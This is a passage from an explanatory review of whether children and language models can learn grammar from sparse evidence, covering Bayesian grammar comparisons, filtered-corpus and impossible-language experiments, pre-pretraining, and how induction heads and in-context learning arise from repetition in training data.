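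To judge whether such a number is enough, Legate and Yang compared it with the evidence for something else that children learn at about the same age. English-speaking children stop leaving out the subjects of sentences at around three. The evidence that English requires a subject comes from sentences like "There is a man at the door", which make up about 1.2% of what adults say to children. The crucial questions make up 0.03% of the sentences in Nina's transcripts, about 40 times less. Legate and Yang concluded that these questions are too rare to explain what children know.

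This comparison assumes that the two rules require similar amounts of direct evidence. Perfors and colleagues object that it leaves out indirect evidence, which may be much richer for one rule than for the other. Neither side has shown whether 500 examples are enough, and no count could settle this without an account of how the child learns. Legate and Yang also point out that the child has more than two rules to choose from. For example, simple questions also fit a rule that moves the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number.

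### Choosing a whole grammar

Perfors and colleagues asked whether ordinary speech to children gives enough evidence that language in general is hierarchical, rather than whether a child could learn the question rule in isolation. They used a Bayesian method, in which a learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability before seeing any data, then multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true.

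The likelihood favours narrow hypotheses, an effect called the size principle. Suppose one grammar allows 1,000 sentences, all equally probable, and another allows those and 1,000 more. A sentence that fits both has a probability of 1/1,000 under the first and 1/2,000 under the second. Each such sentence therefore doubles the odds in favour of the narrower grammar, and ten independent sentences multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the learner had initially considered the wider grammar 1,000 times more probable, the two would now be almost equally probable. But a single sentence that only the wider grammar allows would rule out the narrower one.

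On its own, the size principle favours a grammar that only lists the sentences heard so far and cannot produce new ones. A preference for simple grammars has to balance this, so Perfors and colleagues gave long grammars low prior probabilities. They compared several grammars on adult speech to Adam. They replaced each word with its part of speech and removed some of the most complex sentences, which left 2,336 distinct sentence patterns. The scores below are natural logarithms of probabilities, so less negative numbers are better.

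| Grammar | Number of rules | Prior (simplicity) | Likelihood (fit) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of all patterns heard | 2,336 | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| Any word can follow any other | 25 | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
| Best linear grammar | 169 | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
| Best hierarchical grammar | 120 | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |

The hierarchical grammar fits the data slightly worse than the linear one because it gives some probability to sentences that nobody said to Adam. It scores better overall because it is simpler: it can describe a noun phrase once and reuse the description anywhere in a sentence, while the linear grammar needs separate rules for different positions. The difference of 101 in the total makes the hierarchical grammar more than 10⁴³ times as probable.

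The hierarchical grammar also accepted "Can eagles that are alive fly?" and rejected "Are eagles that alive can fly?", while the linear grammar accepted neither. Adam's transcripts contained no questions of this form, but they did contain simple questions, and statements such as "Eagles that are alive can fly". The hierarchical grammar combined the two patterns, so indirect evidence was enough for this learner to get the crucial case right.

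However, the result for the same speech from Adam's parents depended on how the learner treated repetition. The table counts each sentence pattern once. When Perfors and colleagues counted all 21,671 sentences, including repeats, the best linear grammar beat the best hierarchical one by about 10,000 points, because the repeats gave fit much more weight relative to simplicity. They then tried a learner that assumes speakers sometimes reuse whole remembered sentences instead of building them from the grammar. For this learner, the hierarchical grammar won again, by about 300 points.

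Perfors and colleagues claim only that an ideal learner could discover that language is hierarchical. They assumed the learner already knew every word's part of speech, and they wrote many of the candidate grammars by hand, so the learner did not have to search the full range of possible grammars as a child would.

### Where the preferences come from

Nativists, who believe that some knowledge of language is innate, can reply that a Bayesian learner needs a set of hypotheses and a prior before it hears its first sentence, and that these have to come from somewhere. *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, 2011), which Chomsky co-wrote, still defends innate constraints that make grammars depend on structure.

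Perfors and colleagues agree that learners need constraints. Their learner could represent hierarchical grammars from the start, and it preferred short ones. They deny only that the constraints must be specific to language, since people also use hierarchies to think about families and organisations. A learner may even acquire some of its constraints from data. *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott, 2010) models how this could happen with verbs. But a learner needs some earlier preference to guide it in acquiring a constraint, and the origin of that preference still has to be explained.

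The central question about children is whether the starting preferences are specific to language. For predicting what a learner will get from a corpus, the more important point is that every learner has such preferences and they affect what it learns. Two learners can fit the same corpus equally well and still treat a new sentence differently, so the data determine what is learned only for a given learner.

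Anyone who forecasts from the corpus alone therefore assumes an inductive bias, even if they never mention it. For example, the finding that factual recall rises with the logarithm of a fact's frequency describes neural networks trained in broadly similar ways. A program that stored the whole corpus and searched it could retrieve a fact that appeared once as reliably as one that appeared 10,000 times, but it could return only what the corpus stated.

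Forecasters can often leave the bias unstated because most language models have similar designs and training. They can measure how earlier models generalised and assume the next one will generalise in the same way. This assumption becomes risky when developers change the design or the training, as OpenAI did with o1.

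## Tests with language models trained on child-sized and filtered text

Researchers can prevent a language model from ever seeing a certain kind of question, which they can't do with a child. They remove every sentence that gives direct evidence for some construction from a corpus, then train a new model on the rest. If the model learns the construction anyway, either it used indirect evidence or the filter missed some of the direct evidence.

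### How to filter a corpus

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, applied this method to 15 constructions in English Wikipedia. One was the agreement in sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", where the verb agrees with "sketch" and not with the nearer word "lights". The researchers removed every sentence whose subject contained a phrase like "of lights", which was 18.5% of the corpus. The remaining text still had such phrases after objects, as well as verbs agreeing with simpler subjects, and a model could combine the two to get sentences of the removed kind right.

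The usual test uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, only one of which is grammatical. The model passes if it gives a higher probability to "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" than to "A sketch of lights don't appear", so guessing would score 50%. The best-known collection, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. In Patil and colleagues' illustrative example, filtering lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 74.2%. They describe the effect across all 15 constructions as quite low. This result also matters to developers who try to remove hazardous material from training data.

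Besides transformers, they trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary of what came before. The transformers predicted ordinary text with lower loss, but they generalized to the missing constructions no better than the LSTMs did.

Wikipedia is very unlike what a child hears. BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 10 or 100 million words of text closer to a child's experience, and many researchers now use its corpora. However, the competition doesn't limit how many times a model trains on the text, and Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) point out in *Learning to Learn a Language* that winning entries go through it hundreds of times.

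### POSH-BENCH

Yang and colleagues brought filtering and child-sized text together in POSH-BENCH, which tests the constructions that linguists most often cite when they argue that children hear too little. It covers four:

- **Question formation.** "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" is correct, and "Did the man who the boy see will leave?" is not.
- **Islands**, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. One can ask "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
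- **Binding**, which determines what a word like "herself" can refer to. "The boy said the girl likes herself" is correct, and the same sentence with "himself" is not.
- **"Wanna".** "When do you wanna laugh?" is correct, and "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

The training corpora contain 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words, while children hear very roughly 10 to 50 million by the age of five. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller corpora is transcribed speech, including speech to children and film subtitles, and the rest is simple writing such as children's stories.

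Only two of the constructions had direct evidence to remove. The filter for question formation removed 0.22% of sentences and the one for binding removed 0.067%. The true rates of direct evidence are probably lower, because the filters were built to remove doubtful cases as well. Among 1,000 remaining sentences with a word like "herself", the researchers still found six that they should have removed. For comparison, they also made versions of the corpora with the direct evidence put back at its natural rate and the total number of sentences unchanged.

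They trained transformers, LSTMs and a five-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. The scores below are percentages of minimal pairs, and those for the transformers and LSTMs are averages over three training runs.

| Model and corpus | Islands | Question formation | Binding | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 10 million words, direct evidence removed | 68.2 | 55.7 | 52.8 | 77.7 |
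| Transformer, 10 million, direct evidence restored | 67.9 | 55.0 | 53.4 | 64.9 |
| LSTM, 10 million, removed | 74.7 | 53.4 | 49.8 | 65.3 |
| Five-gram, 10 million, removed | 58.3 | 60.7 | 45.3 | 77.4 |
| Transformer, 50 million, removed | 72.2 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 84.9 |
| Transformer, 50 million, restored | 76.2 | 54.1 | 62.1 | 75.2 |
| Transformer, 100 million, unfiltered | 81.5 | 51.9 | 73.1 | 92.1 |
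| LSTM, 100 million, unfiltered | 82.8 | 45.1 | 75.9 | 82.1 |

With 10 million words and no direct evidence, the transformers scored above chance on all four constructions. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can extract hierarchical rules from indirect evidence alone. This is doubtful for question formation and "wanna", because the five-gram model, which cannot represent hierarchy, beat the transformer on the first and matched it on the second. Short sequences of words may therefore be enough to reach these scores. The evidence is stronger for islands, where the five-gram model did clearly worse.

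The averages also hide large differences. At 10 million words, the transformers got 94% of the pairs right for one type of island and 37% for another. On binding, they scored 61% when they had to tell a nearby noun from a distant one, but 45% when the wrong noun was inside the subject, like "girl" in "the girl's dad likes himself". After 100 million words, these two binding scores were 91% and 55%.

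Restoring direct evidence to the training text had no consistent effect on scores, which is the most awkward result for anyone trying to predict abilities from a corpus. For question formation, removing the evidence seemed to help slightly, perhaps because the removed sentences are long and complicated. Scores on "wanna" changed a lot, although the filters targeted other constructions. At 10 million words, restoring the evidence lowered the transformers' score by 13 points and raised the LSTMs' by 9, but scores also varied by about this much between runs of the same model.

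The amount of text was a better guide, though not for every construction. Scores on islands, binding and "wanna" rose as the corpus grew, but question formation, the central example in the debate, was still at chance after 100 million words. Larger models did better on it, which extrapolating from the smaller corpora would not have predicted. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has the same design but was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, and it scored 78.7%. GPT-5.4, which the researchers tested by asking it which sentence was grammatical, scored at least 96.8% on every type of question.

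In one case, simply counting a word in the training data would have predicted poor performance. Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored only 25.6% on "wanna", and even in the 100-million-word Wikipedia corpus the word occurs in about one in 9,000 sentences.

Yang and colleagues also tried to make the 10-million-word transformers learn more the way children might. They trained some on nested brackets before any English, trained others to give more weight to words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure, and made others focus on recent words at first, to imitate a young child's short memory. None of the changes helped with everything. The version with grammatical structure did best on general tests of grammar, including BLiMP. On POSH-BENCH it helped with binding and question formation but not with islands, where a combination of brackets and short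 memory worked better.

### Where the indirect evidence is

If models can learn a construction from sentences that do not contain it, a forecaster would want to know which sentences to count. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, looked for the sentences that help models learn phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. These phrases appear 2,448 times in the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, in about 0.02% of its utterances.

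Their test was harder than a minimal pair because the model had to prefer the correct phrase to four corrupted ones, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Transformers trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and those retrained after the researchers removed all 2,448 examples of the construction still scored 47%. Models that only counted two-word or four-word sequences scored 0% even with the examples left in, so such counts can't explain the transformers' scores, though they might explain some of the POSH-BENCH results.

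The researchers then removed more common constructions from which the models might have learned the rare one. Removing phrases like "a few days" made a clear difference, as did removing sentences that treat a quantity as singular, like "six months is a long time". Each of these constructions occurs more than 50,000 times in the corpus. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine", which look more like the rare construction, had almost no effect. Removing a much larger random set of sentences did less harm, so the loss of text alone does not explain the results. The related constructions mattered mainly when the models had seen no direct examples of the rare one.

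Models also learned the phrase better from examples with many different adjectives and nouns than from the same number of examples that repeated a few. A model can therefore learn a construction better from one corpus than from another, even if the construction appears equally often in both.

This approach requires someone to guess in advance which constructions are related. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, avoided this by using influence functions, the method that Ruis and colleagues used to trace answers to mathematical questions. They took the 15 constructions and the filters of Patil and colleagues, and estimated how much each of 2.4 million training sentences had helped a model prefer the correct member of a minimal pair. For each construction, they set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, and trained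 again.

Removing the indirect examples lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every construction in all five sets of models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. For the five constructions with at least 60,000 direct examples, removing 60,000 of them lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect ones. Direct examples typically made up only about 6% of the 60,000 most influential sentences overall.

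Influential sentences usually shared some of the construction's structure. For example, one test pair involved patients "who can sell some couch" and who did not investigate "themselves". The sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped with this pair, although it has no relative clause like the one in the test. Compared with random sentences, the influential ones met about five times as many of the grammatical conditions the filters used to recognise direct evidence, but shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences.

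The size of these losses supports only limited conclusions. The researchers used one set of test pairs to choose the sentences and another to measure the losses, but both sets came from the same templates. The largest losses also tended to occur where the original models had barely learned the construction. The method cannot make a forecast from the corpus alone, because it needs a trained model to identify which sentences matter. Checking its selections took 270 further training runs, with models far smaller than any commercial one.

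### Impossible languages

Researchers can also test for a learner's own biases by changing the text so that no human could learn it. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If that were true, a model would learn any regular pattern equally well, however unlike a human language it was.

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim by training GPT-2 models on altered versions of the BabyLM corpus. In some versions they shuffled or reversed the words of each sentence. In others they moved the verb's singular or plural ending to four words after the verb, because linguists generally hold that no human grammar has rules that depend on counting words. The models learned ordinary English faster than the altered versions, and randomly shuffled sentences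 were the hardest to learn.

Random shuffling proves little, since it destroys information and no learner could predict the shuffled text as well as English. A fixed shuffle is more informative because the new order depends only on the length of the sentence. Anyone who knows the rule can restore the original, so a perfect predictor would do equally well on both versions. GPT-2 did worse on the version with the fixed shuffle, so the difference must come from the way it learns.

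Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment with nine languages and six kinds of alteration. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. It was easier in eight of the nine languages when they swapped neighbouring words throughout, but in only two of nine when they reversed whole sentences or swapped the first and third words. The last of these changes leaves most of each sentence intact, so perhaps it should not make much difference. Their models also differed from those of Kallini and colleagues in how they divided up text and in some training settings, and Ziv and colleagues concede that these choices could have affected the results.

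Other papers disagree about whether impossible languages are harder for models to learn. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that a small GPT-2's final loss was about twice as high on two impossible variants as on natural language. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) disputes claims of this kind, arguing that models often learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, and that the difficult ones are simply more complex or random. The linguist Tim Hunter has objected to the comparison made in the counting experiment. He points out that the ordinary version put the verb's ending directly after the verb, which requires no knowledge of phrases, so the experiment did not compare counting with a rule based on grammatical structure.

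The dispute remains open, partly because average loss is a coarse measure for settling it. But even Kallini and colleagues found only differences of degree, and their models kept improving on languages that no child could learn. A model can therefore pick up regularities in a corpus even when they don't look natural.

### What empiricists and nativists conclude

These experiments give considerable support to empiricists, who think that general learning abilities are enough for language. The transformers had no built-in grammar, yet they learned parts of several constructions that were supposed to be beyond them, in some cases from an amount of text that a small child might hear. The study of "a beautiful five days" identifies some of the ordinary phrases that made this learning possible.

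Nativists can answer that the models learned too little and too slowly. In one study of binding, children aged four to four and a half answered correctly 57.5% of the time, and six-year-olds 89.4%. Transformers trained on 100 million words, which is more than most six-year-olds have heard, reached 73.1%. The children took a different kind of test, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the children clearly improved faster. Ziv and colleagues add that if GPT-2 does not share the human preference for possible languages, its successes are not evidence against strong innate preferences in people.

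Yang and colleagues think their results count against the claim that learners can acquire these constructions only through innate grammar. They also think that learning as efficiently as a child requires some bias that their models lacked. The first conclusion seems safe for the constructions where the models did well and simple word sequences cannot explain their success. It is weakest for question formation, the example most people argue about.

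The failures are harder to interpret than the successes. If one model learns a rule from a corpus, that shows the corpus contained the evidence for it, but a model can fail because of its design or training even when the evidence is there. To argue from the failures, a nativist needs some reason to think that other general-purpose learners would fail too.

### The same text, a different learner

Researchers can also test this directly by changing the learner and keeping the text the same. In pre-pretraining, they train a model briefly on artificial sequences before training it on ordinary text. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) used this method in *Injecting structural hints* to give a model a chosen inductive bias before training it on English, Japanese or Basque.

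A common choice of artificial language is a Dyck language, which consists of correctly nested brackets such as ( [ { } ] ). To predict which bracket closes next, a model has to keep track of which ones are still open, much as a reader has to remember the subject of a sentence while reading a relative clause. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) found that a model with a billion weights reached the same loss with 33% fewer tokens when it was first trained on an artificial language of this kind. Some of the attention components that formed during this first stage were still important when the model later handled English grammar.

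In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) used logical proofs instead of brackets. They generated the proofs from 247 rules of inference, trained a model with 254 million weights on them, and then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of web text. They gave the same web text to models trained first on brackets and to models with no earlier training. On 17 language tasks, including word formation and reading comprehension, the final scores were 87.4% after logic, 80.3% after brackets and 77.3% with no earlier training. These results may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of the models trained first on logic or brackets reached 80%.

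The loss barely reflected these differences. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was 11.07 after logic, 11.07 after brackets, and 11.18 with no preparation. BLiMP scores were also close. Knowing the corpus, the model's size and even its final loss would not have been enough to predict the ten-point difference in accuracy on these tasks.

Other results are much less encouraging. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, note that the 33% saving came from a single training run. They tried Dyck languages and a variant with crossing brackets on six European languages, and ran each experiment from three random starting points. They tested their smallest models on 48 combinations of natural language, artificial language and tokenizer (the procedure that cuts text into tokens). The method helped in all three runs for 20 combinations, hurt in all three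 for six, and helped in some runs but hurt in others for the remaining 22.

English was the most reliable, with seven consistent gains out of eight, which may be why earlier work on English looked so promising. The researchers found almost no relation between the gains and more than 20 properties of the languages, such as sentence length, variety of word forms and depth of grammatical structure. They had expected languages with many crossing grammatical links to benefit more from crossing brackets, but these languages did not.

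Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich went furthest by leaving out natural language altogether. They trained a transformer with 300 million weights on 150 billion bytes produced by small random programs. Each program updates between 8 and 32 linked variables, some of them only at long intervals, and outputs one byte at a time. Every training sequence came from a new program, so memorising sequences didn't help, and the model could lower its loss only by inferring the rest of a sequence from its start.

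They then gave the model Wikipedia articles in six languages without changing its weights. A model that treats every byte as equally likely needs 8 bits to encode each one. After a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, this model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. When given numbers instead of text, it learned to count and to identify the larger of two numbers. It identified the larger number correctly 97% of the time when one was twice the other, and 68% of the time when they were close.

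A count of direct evidence in the training data would have been zero for all six languages. There was hardly any indirect evidence in the usual sense either, since the data contained no words or phrases. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich measured only how well the model predicted text, which is far from enough to show that it had learned English grammar. The model also predicted Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models do.

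The random programs can produce sequences that statistically resemble natural text, with a few very common symbols, many rare ones, and links between distant parts. The researchers chose the settings for training by checking how well the resulting models handled real language, and these were not the settings that matched natural text most closely. The resemblance is therefore not enough to conclude that these properties are what a model needs.

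## How repetition in text produces learning from the prompt

The model that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained on random programs learned to predict Wikipedia from the articles in its prompt, while its weights stayed fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern or task from the prompt alone. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt contains no instruction to name a nationality.

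Researchers understand learning from the prompt better than any other ability that language models acquire unasked. They know the mechanism behind its simplest form and several properties of training data that encourage it, and they have a formula for when the mechanism appears.

### How an induction head works

The simplest form of learning from the prompt is copying. Suppose a text begins "Zorbel Quint moved to Leeds. Later Zorbel", and each word is one token. The next word is probably "Quint". A model cannot have memorised the name, because it is invented, but it can find the earlier "Zorbel" and repeat the word that followed it. In general, the text contains A B … A, and the model predicts B.

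*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traced this behaviour to pairs of attention heads in different layers. (A layer usually runs several attention operations side by side, and each one is a head.) The pair works like this:

1. In the earlier layer, a head at each position copies information from the token just before it. The list of numbers at "Quint" now also records that "Zorbel" came before.
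2. In the later layer, the induction head at the final "Zorbel" computes a query that matches any position whose record of the preceding token is "Zorbel". The match is at "Quint".
3. The head copies "Quint" from that position, which makes it more probable as the next token.

A single layer is not enough because all its heads work at the same time, on the same starting numbers. At "Quint", those numbers encode only the word and its position. A head at the final "Zorbel" could find the first "Zorbel", but copying from there would only give "Zorbel" again.

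Induction heads cause some in-context learning. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and the models then predicted artificial sequences no better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

### Clusters, rare items and shifting meanings

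In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked what kind of data makes a model learn from its context. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence had eight images, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. In most experiments each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by memorising the labels and ignoring the first eight images.

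To test in-context learning, the researchers showed two characters that the model had never seen, four times each, and gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random. Guessing would be right half the time. They tested memory separately, with familiar characters that did not appear among the eight examples. Three properties of the training data favoured in-context learning:

- **Clustering, or burstiness.** In a bursty sequence, the character in the ninth image had already appeared three times. The more of these sequences the training data contained, the better the models learned from context. Words behave similarly: most documents never mention a given surname, but one that does may repeat it many times.
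- **Many rare classes.** In-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and each one became rarer. It improved again with 12,800, which the researchers made by rotating and flipping the images. Clustering without a large number of classes was not enough.
- **Shifting meanings.** It also improved when a character could have several labels, with only one in use in any given sequence. Greater variety among the drawings of a character had a similar effect.

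These changes also made the models worse at memorising. Language models both memorise and learn from context, and Chan and colleagues found a possible reason in the unequal frequencies of words. In a Zipfian distribution, the item with frequency rank x has a probability proportional to 1/x^α. If α is 1, the hundredth most common item occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one. When all the characters were equally common (α = 0), the models learned only from context. When α was well above 1, they mostly memorised the common characters. At α = 1, they memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from context. Natural languages also have an α of about 1, although the best value may differ under other training conditions.

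Chan and colleagues then used the same data to train LSTMs and a simpler kind of recurrent network, matched to the transformer in size. Neither did better than chance at in-context learning with any of the training settings the researchers tried.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, give a mathematical explanation for the effects of the data in a simplified two-layer transformer. The model first memorises which token usually follows each common one. After that, it makes few errors on common tokens, so training has less reason to build an induction head. The remaining training signal for the induction head is a fraction

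r + (1 − r) · v

of what it would have been without the memorised answers. Here r is the share of tokens too rare to memorise, and v is how often a common token is followed by something other than its usual partner. If r is 10% and v is 20%, the fraction is 0.28. If both are zero, no signal remains. Clustering has the opposite effect: when the relevant pair appears three times in the context instead of once, the signal is about three times as strong, provided that unrelated pairs greatly outnumber it.

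### Inferring the hidden task

Copying alone cannot explain "Polish", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model works out what kind of document it is in. Biographies, for example, often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that recognises a biography early can predict the rest better, so ordinary training rewards it for inferring a hidden concept that the whole document shares. It can then do the same with a prompt:

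p(next token | prompt) = Σ p(next token | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all the concepts. As with the Bayesian learner of Perfors and colleagues, the evidence adds up quickly. If "name, then nationality" and "name, then occupation" start out equally probable, and each example is four times as probable under the first, then after five examples the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of nationality. The model's weights don't change, but its prediction comes to depend almost entirely on the nationality concept.

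Prompts made of examples differ from real text, in which "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, in their mathematical setting, predictions still approach the best possible accuracy as examples are added, provided that each example reveals more about the shared concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure.

They also trained small models on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts, and these models learned from context. Models trained on a single concept did not, nor did models trained on random sequences containing every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. A list of which pairs occur would therefore not have predicted the ability. The five-concept models failed when a prompt used a concept that was absent from training, whereas those of Chan and colleagues could handle new characters. The two results are compatible because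 a new character is only a new item in a familiar task.

LSTMs did better than transformers on this data. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, they reached 96% accuracy, compared with 85% for the largest transformer. Xie and colleagues think this may be because LSTMs resemble the process that generated the documents. Recurrent networks can therefore learn from the prompt, even though they failed to in the Omniglot experiments.

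Later Bayesian work makes more precise predictions. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on a known number of artificial tasks, such as estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. A model could either identify which training urn it was seeing or use a general method to estimate the mix for any urn. More varied training favoured the general method, but with longer training some models went back to the memorised urns. An equation with three fitted constants predicted the models' outputs throughout training almost perfectly, without using their weights. To apply the equation to web text, someone would first have to determine how many tasks the text contains. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models.

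### Parallel phrases in ordinary text

Web text contains few lists of worked examples but many phrases built on the same pattern. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give the example of a medical text with "mortality rates again in 2015" in one sentence and "Infant mortality in 2013" in the next. To find such pairs automatically, they trained a small GPT-2 for one step on the earlier phrase and checked whether the model became better at predicting the end of the later one.

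They then replaced the last token of the later phrases with random tokens and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the damaged text. In-context learning accuracy, measured as the margin over guessing, fell by 51% on average. Damaging the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it by less than 2%. After fine-tuning on 128 examples, the models did equally well on the tasks, so they had not lost the underlying skills.

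Literal repetition was only part of the cause. When the researchers damaged only pairs of parallel phrases that did not end in the same two tokens, accuracy still fell by 38%. Even copying the input, the task closest to literal repetition, became much harder. Damaging tokens that depended on distant text in ways other than parallel phrasing lowered accuracy by only 17.5%.

This is some of the best evidence from natural text, but the models had already learned to use context before the experiment began. They may have learned from the random tokens to stop relying on that ability, which is different from never acquiring it. Finding the parallel phrases also requires a trained model, so the method does not predict the ability from the corpus alone.

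### When induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, described repetition with two easily counted statistics. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the current stretch of text. Reliability is how often these repeated tokens are followed by the same token as before. In "Zorbel Quint left, Zorbel Quint returned, Zorbel slept", three of the eight words are repeats, so the frequency is 3/8. Only the second "Zorbel" is followed by the same word as before, so the reliability is 1/3.

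The researchers generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of CC-100, a web corpus, while setting the frequency and reliability themselves. They trained 60 small models on different combinations. To detect induction heads, they showed each model a random sequence twice and measured how much attention a head paid to the correct earlier token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Strong heads formed only when the two numbers were high enough together. The fitted boundary, where the predicted score is 0.5, is

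reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

Reliability mattered more than frequency. Heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability 0.9, but not when the frequency was 0.9 and the reliability 0.1, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. In further tests on wholly artificial languages, other properties made a difference only near the boundary between conditions where heads formed and conditions where they didn't. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only if the language had a Zipfian distribution and its words fell into categories.

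The researchers also measured real corpora. The last column below shows the reliability that their formula requires at each frequency.

| Corpus and length of text | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100, 64 tokens | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| CC-100, 1,024 tokens | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| FineWeb, 1,024 tokens | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| The Pile, 1,024 tokens | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

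By this formula, CC-100 should not produce strong induction heads at either length, but models trained on real CC-100 text formed them at both. The boundary therefore cannot yet be used to predict what natural text will produce. The artificial sequences had repeats only in their second half and used a smaller vocabulary. Every token in them was also equally likely to be part of a repeated pair, whereas in real text a surname may follow a first name nearly every time and almost anything can follow "the". Text with an average reliability of 0.14 could still contain many highly reliable pairs.

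For the timing, Aoyama and colleagues trained models on natural text with different batch sizes and context sizes. The batch size B is the number of sequences a model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size C is the number of tokens in each sequence. They defined the emergence point as the first bend in the curve of the attention score. Across 35 models, including six from the Pythia family, the number of tokens N before this point was close to

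N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38, with T = e^13.26, or about 574,000

For a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, 16^0.63 is 5.74 and 1,024^0.38 is 13.93, so N is about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. In three actual runs with these settings, N averaged about 53 million. Doubling the batch size would raise N by 55% but lower the number of updates by 23%.

Model size, which ranged from 50 million to 7 billion weights, made no significant difference. Predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of .986, but part of that agreement is automatic, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, which are also in the formula. In a harder test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance.

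### What the data decide and what the recipe decides

The formula for when induction heads form depends on batch size and context size. These are training settings, not properties of the text, so someone who had only the corpus could not use the formula. The simplest reading is that repetition in the data determines whether induction heads form, while the timing depends on the training settings.

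An experiment with natural text partly supports this. Aoyama and colleagues selected passages to control what share of them contained a repeated pair. When the share was 30%, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the heads develop faster once they had begun to form and made them stronger in the end, but it did not significantly change when they began. The data may well affect timing too, because there were few runs and the heads tended to form earlier with more repetition, as the theory of Musat and colleagues predicts.

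How a model is built and trained also affects whether induction heads form and how many. Models trained on only 16 tokens at a time never developed them, since such short passages rarely contain a repeated pair. Tokenizers that cut words into smaller pieces create more repeats. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion weights a built-in component for copying. The rest of the network then formed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, although the models with the extra component copied better.

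The law has been tested only on models that are small by current standards, with contexts of at most a few thousand tokens. Longer contexts may eventually delay induction heads because the right earlier token becomes harder to find, and the researchers saw hints of this in some of their own runs. They found the law years after others had discovered induction heads, and fitted it to models whose emergence points they could already measure. A developer could now use it to forecast the emergence point in a new run, but nobody in 2019 would have learned from it to look for in-context learning.

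### Few-shot learning needs more than copying

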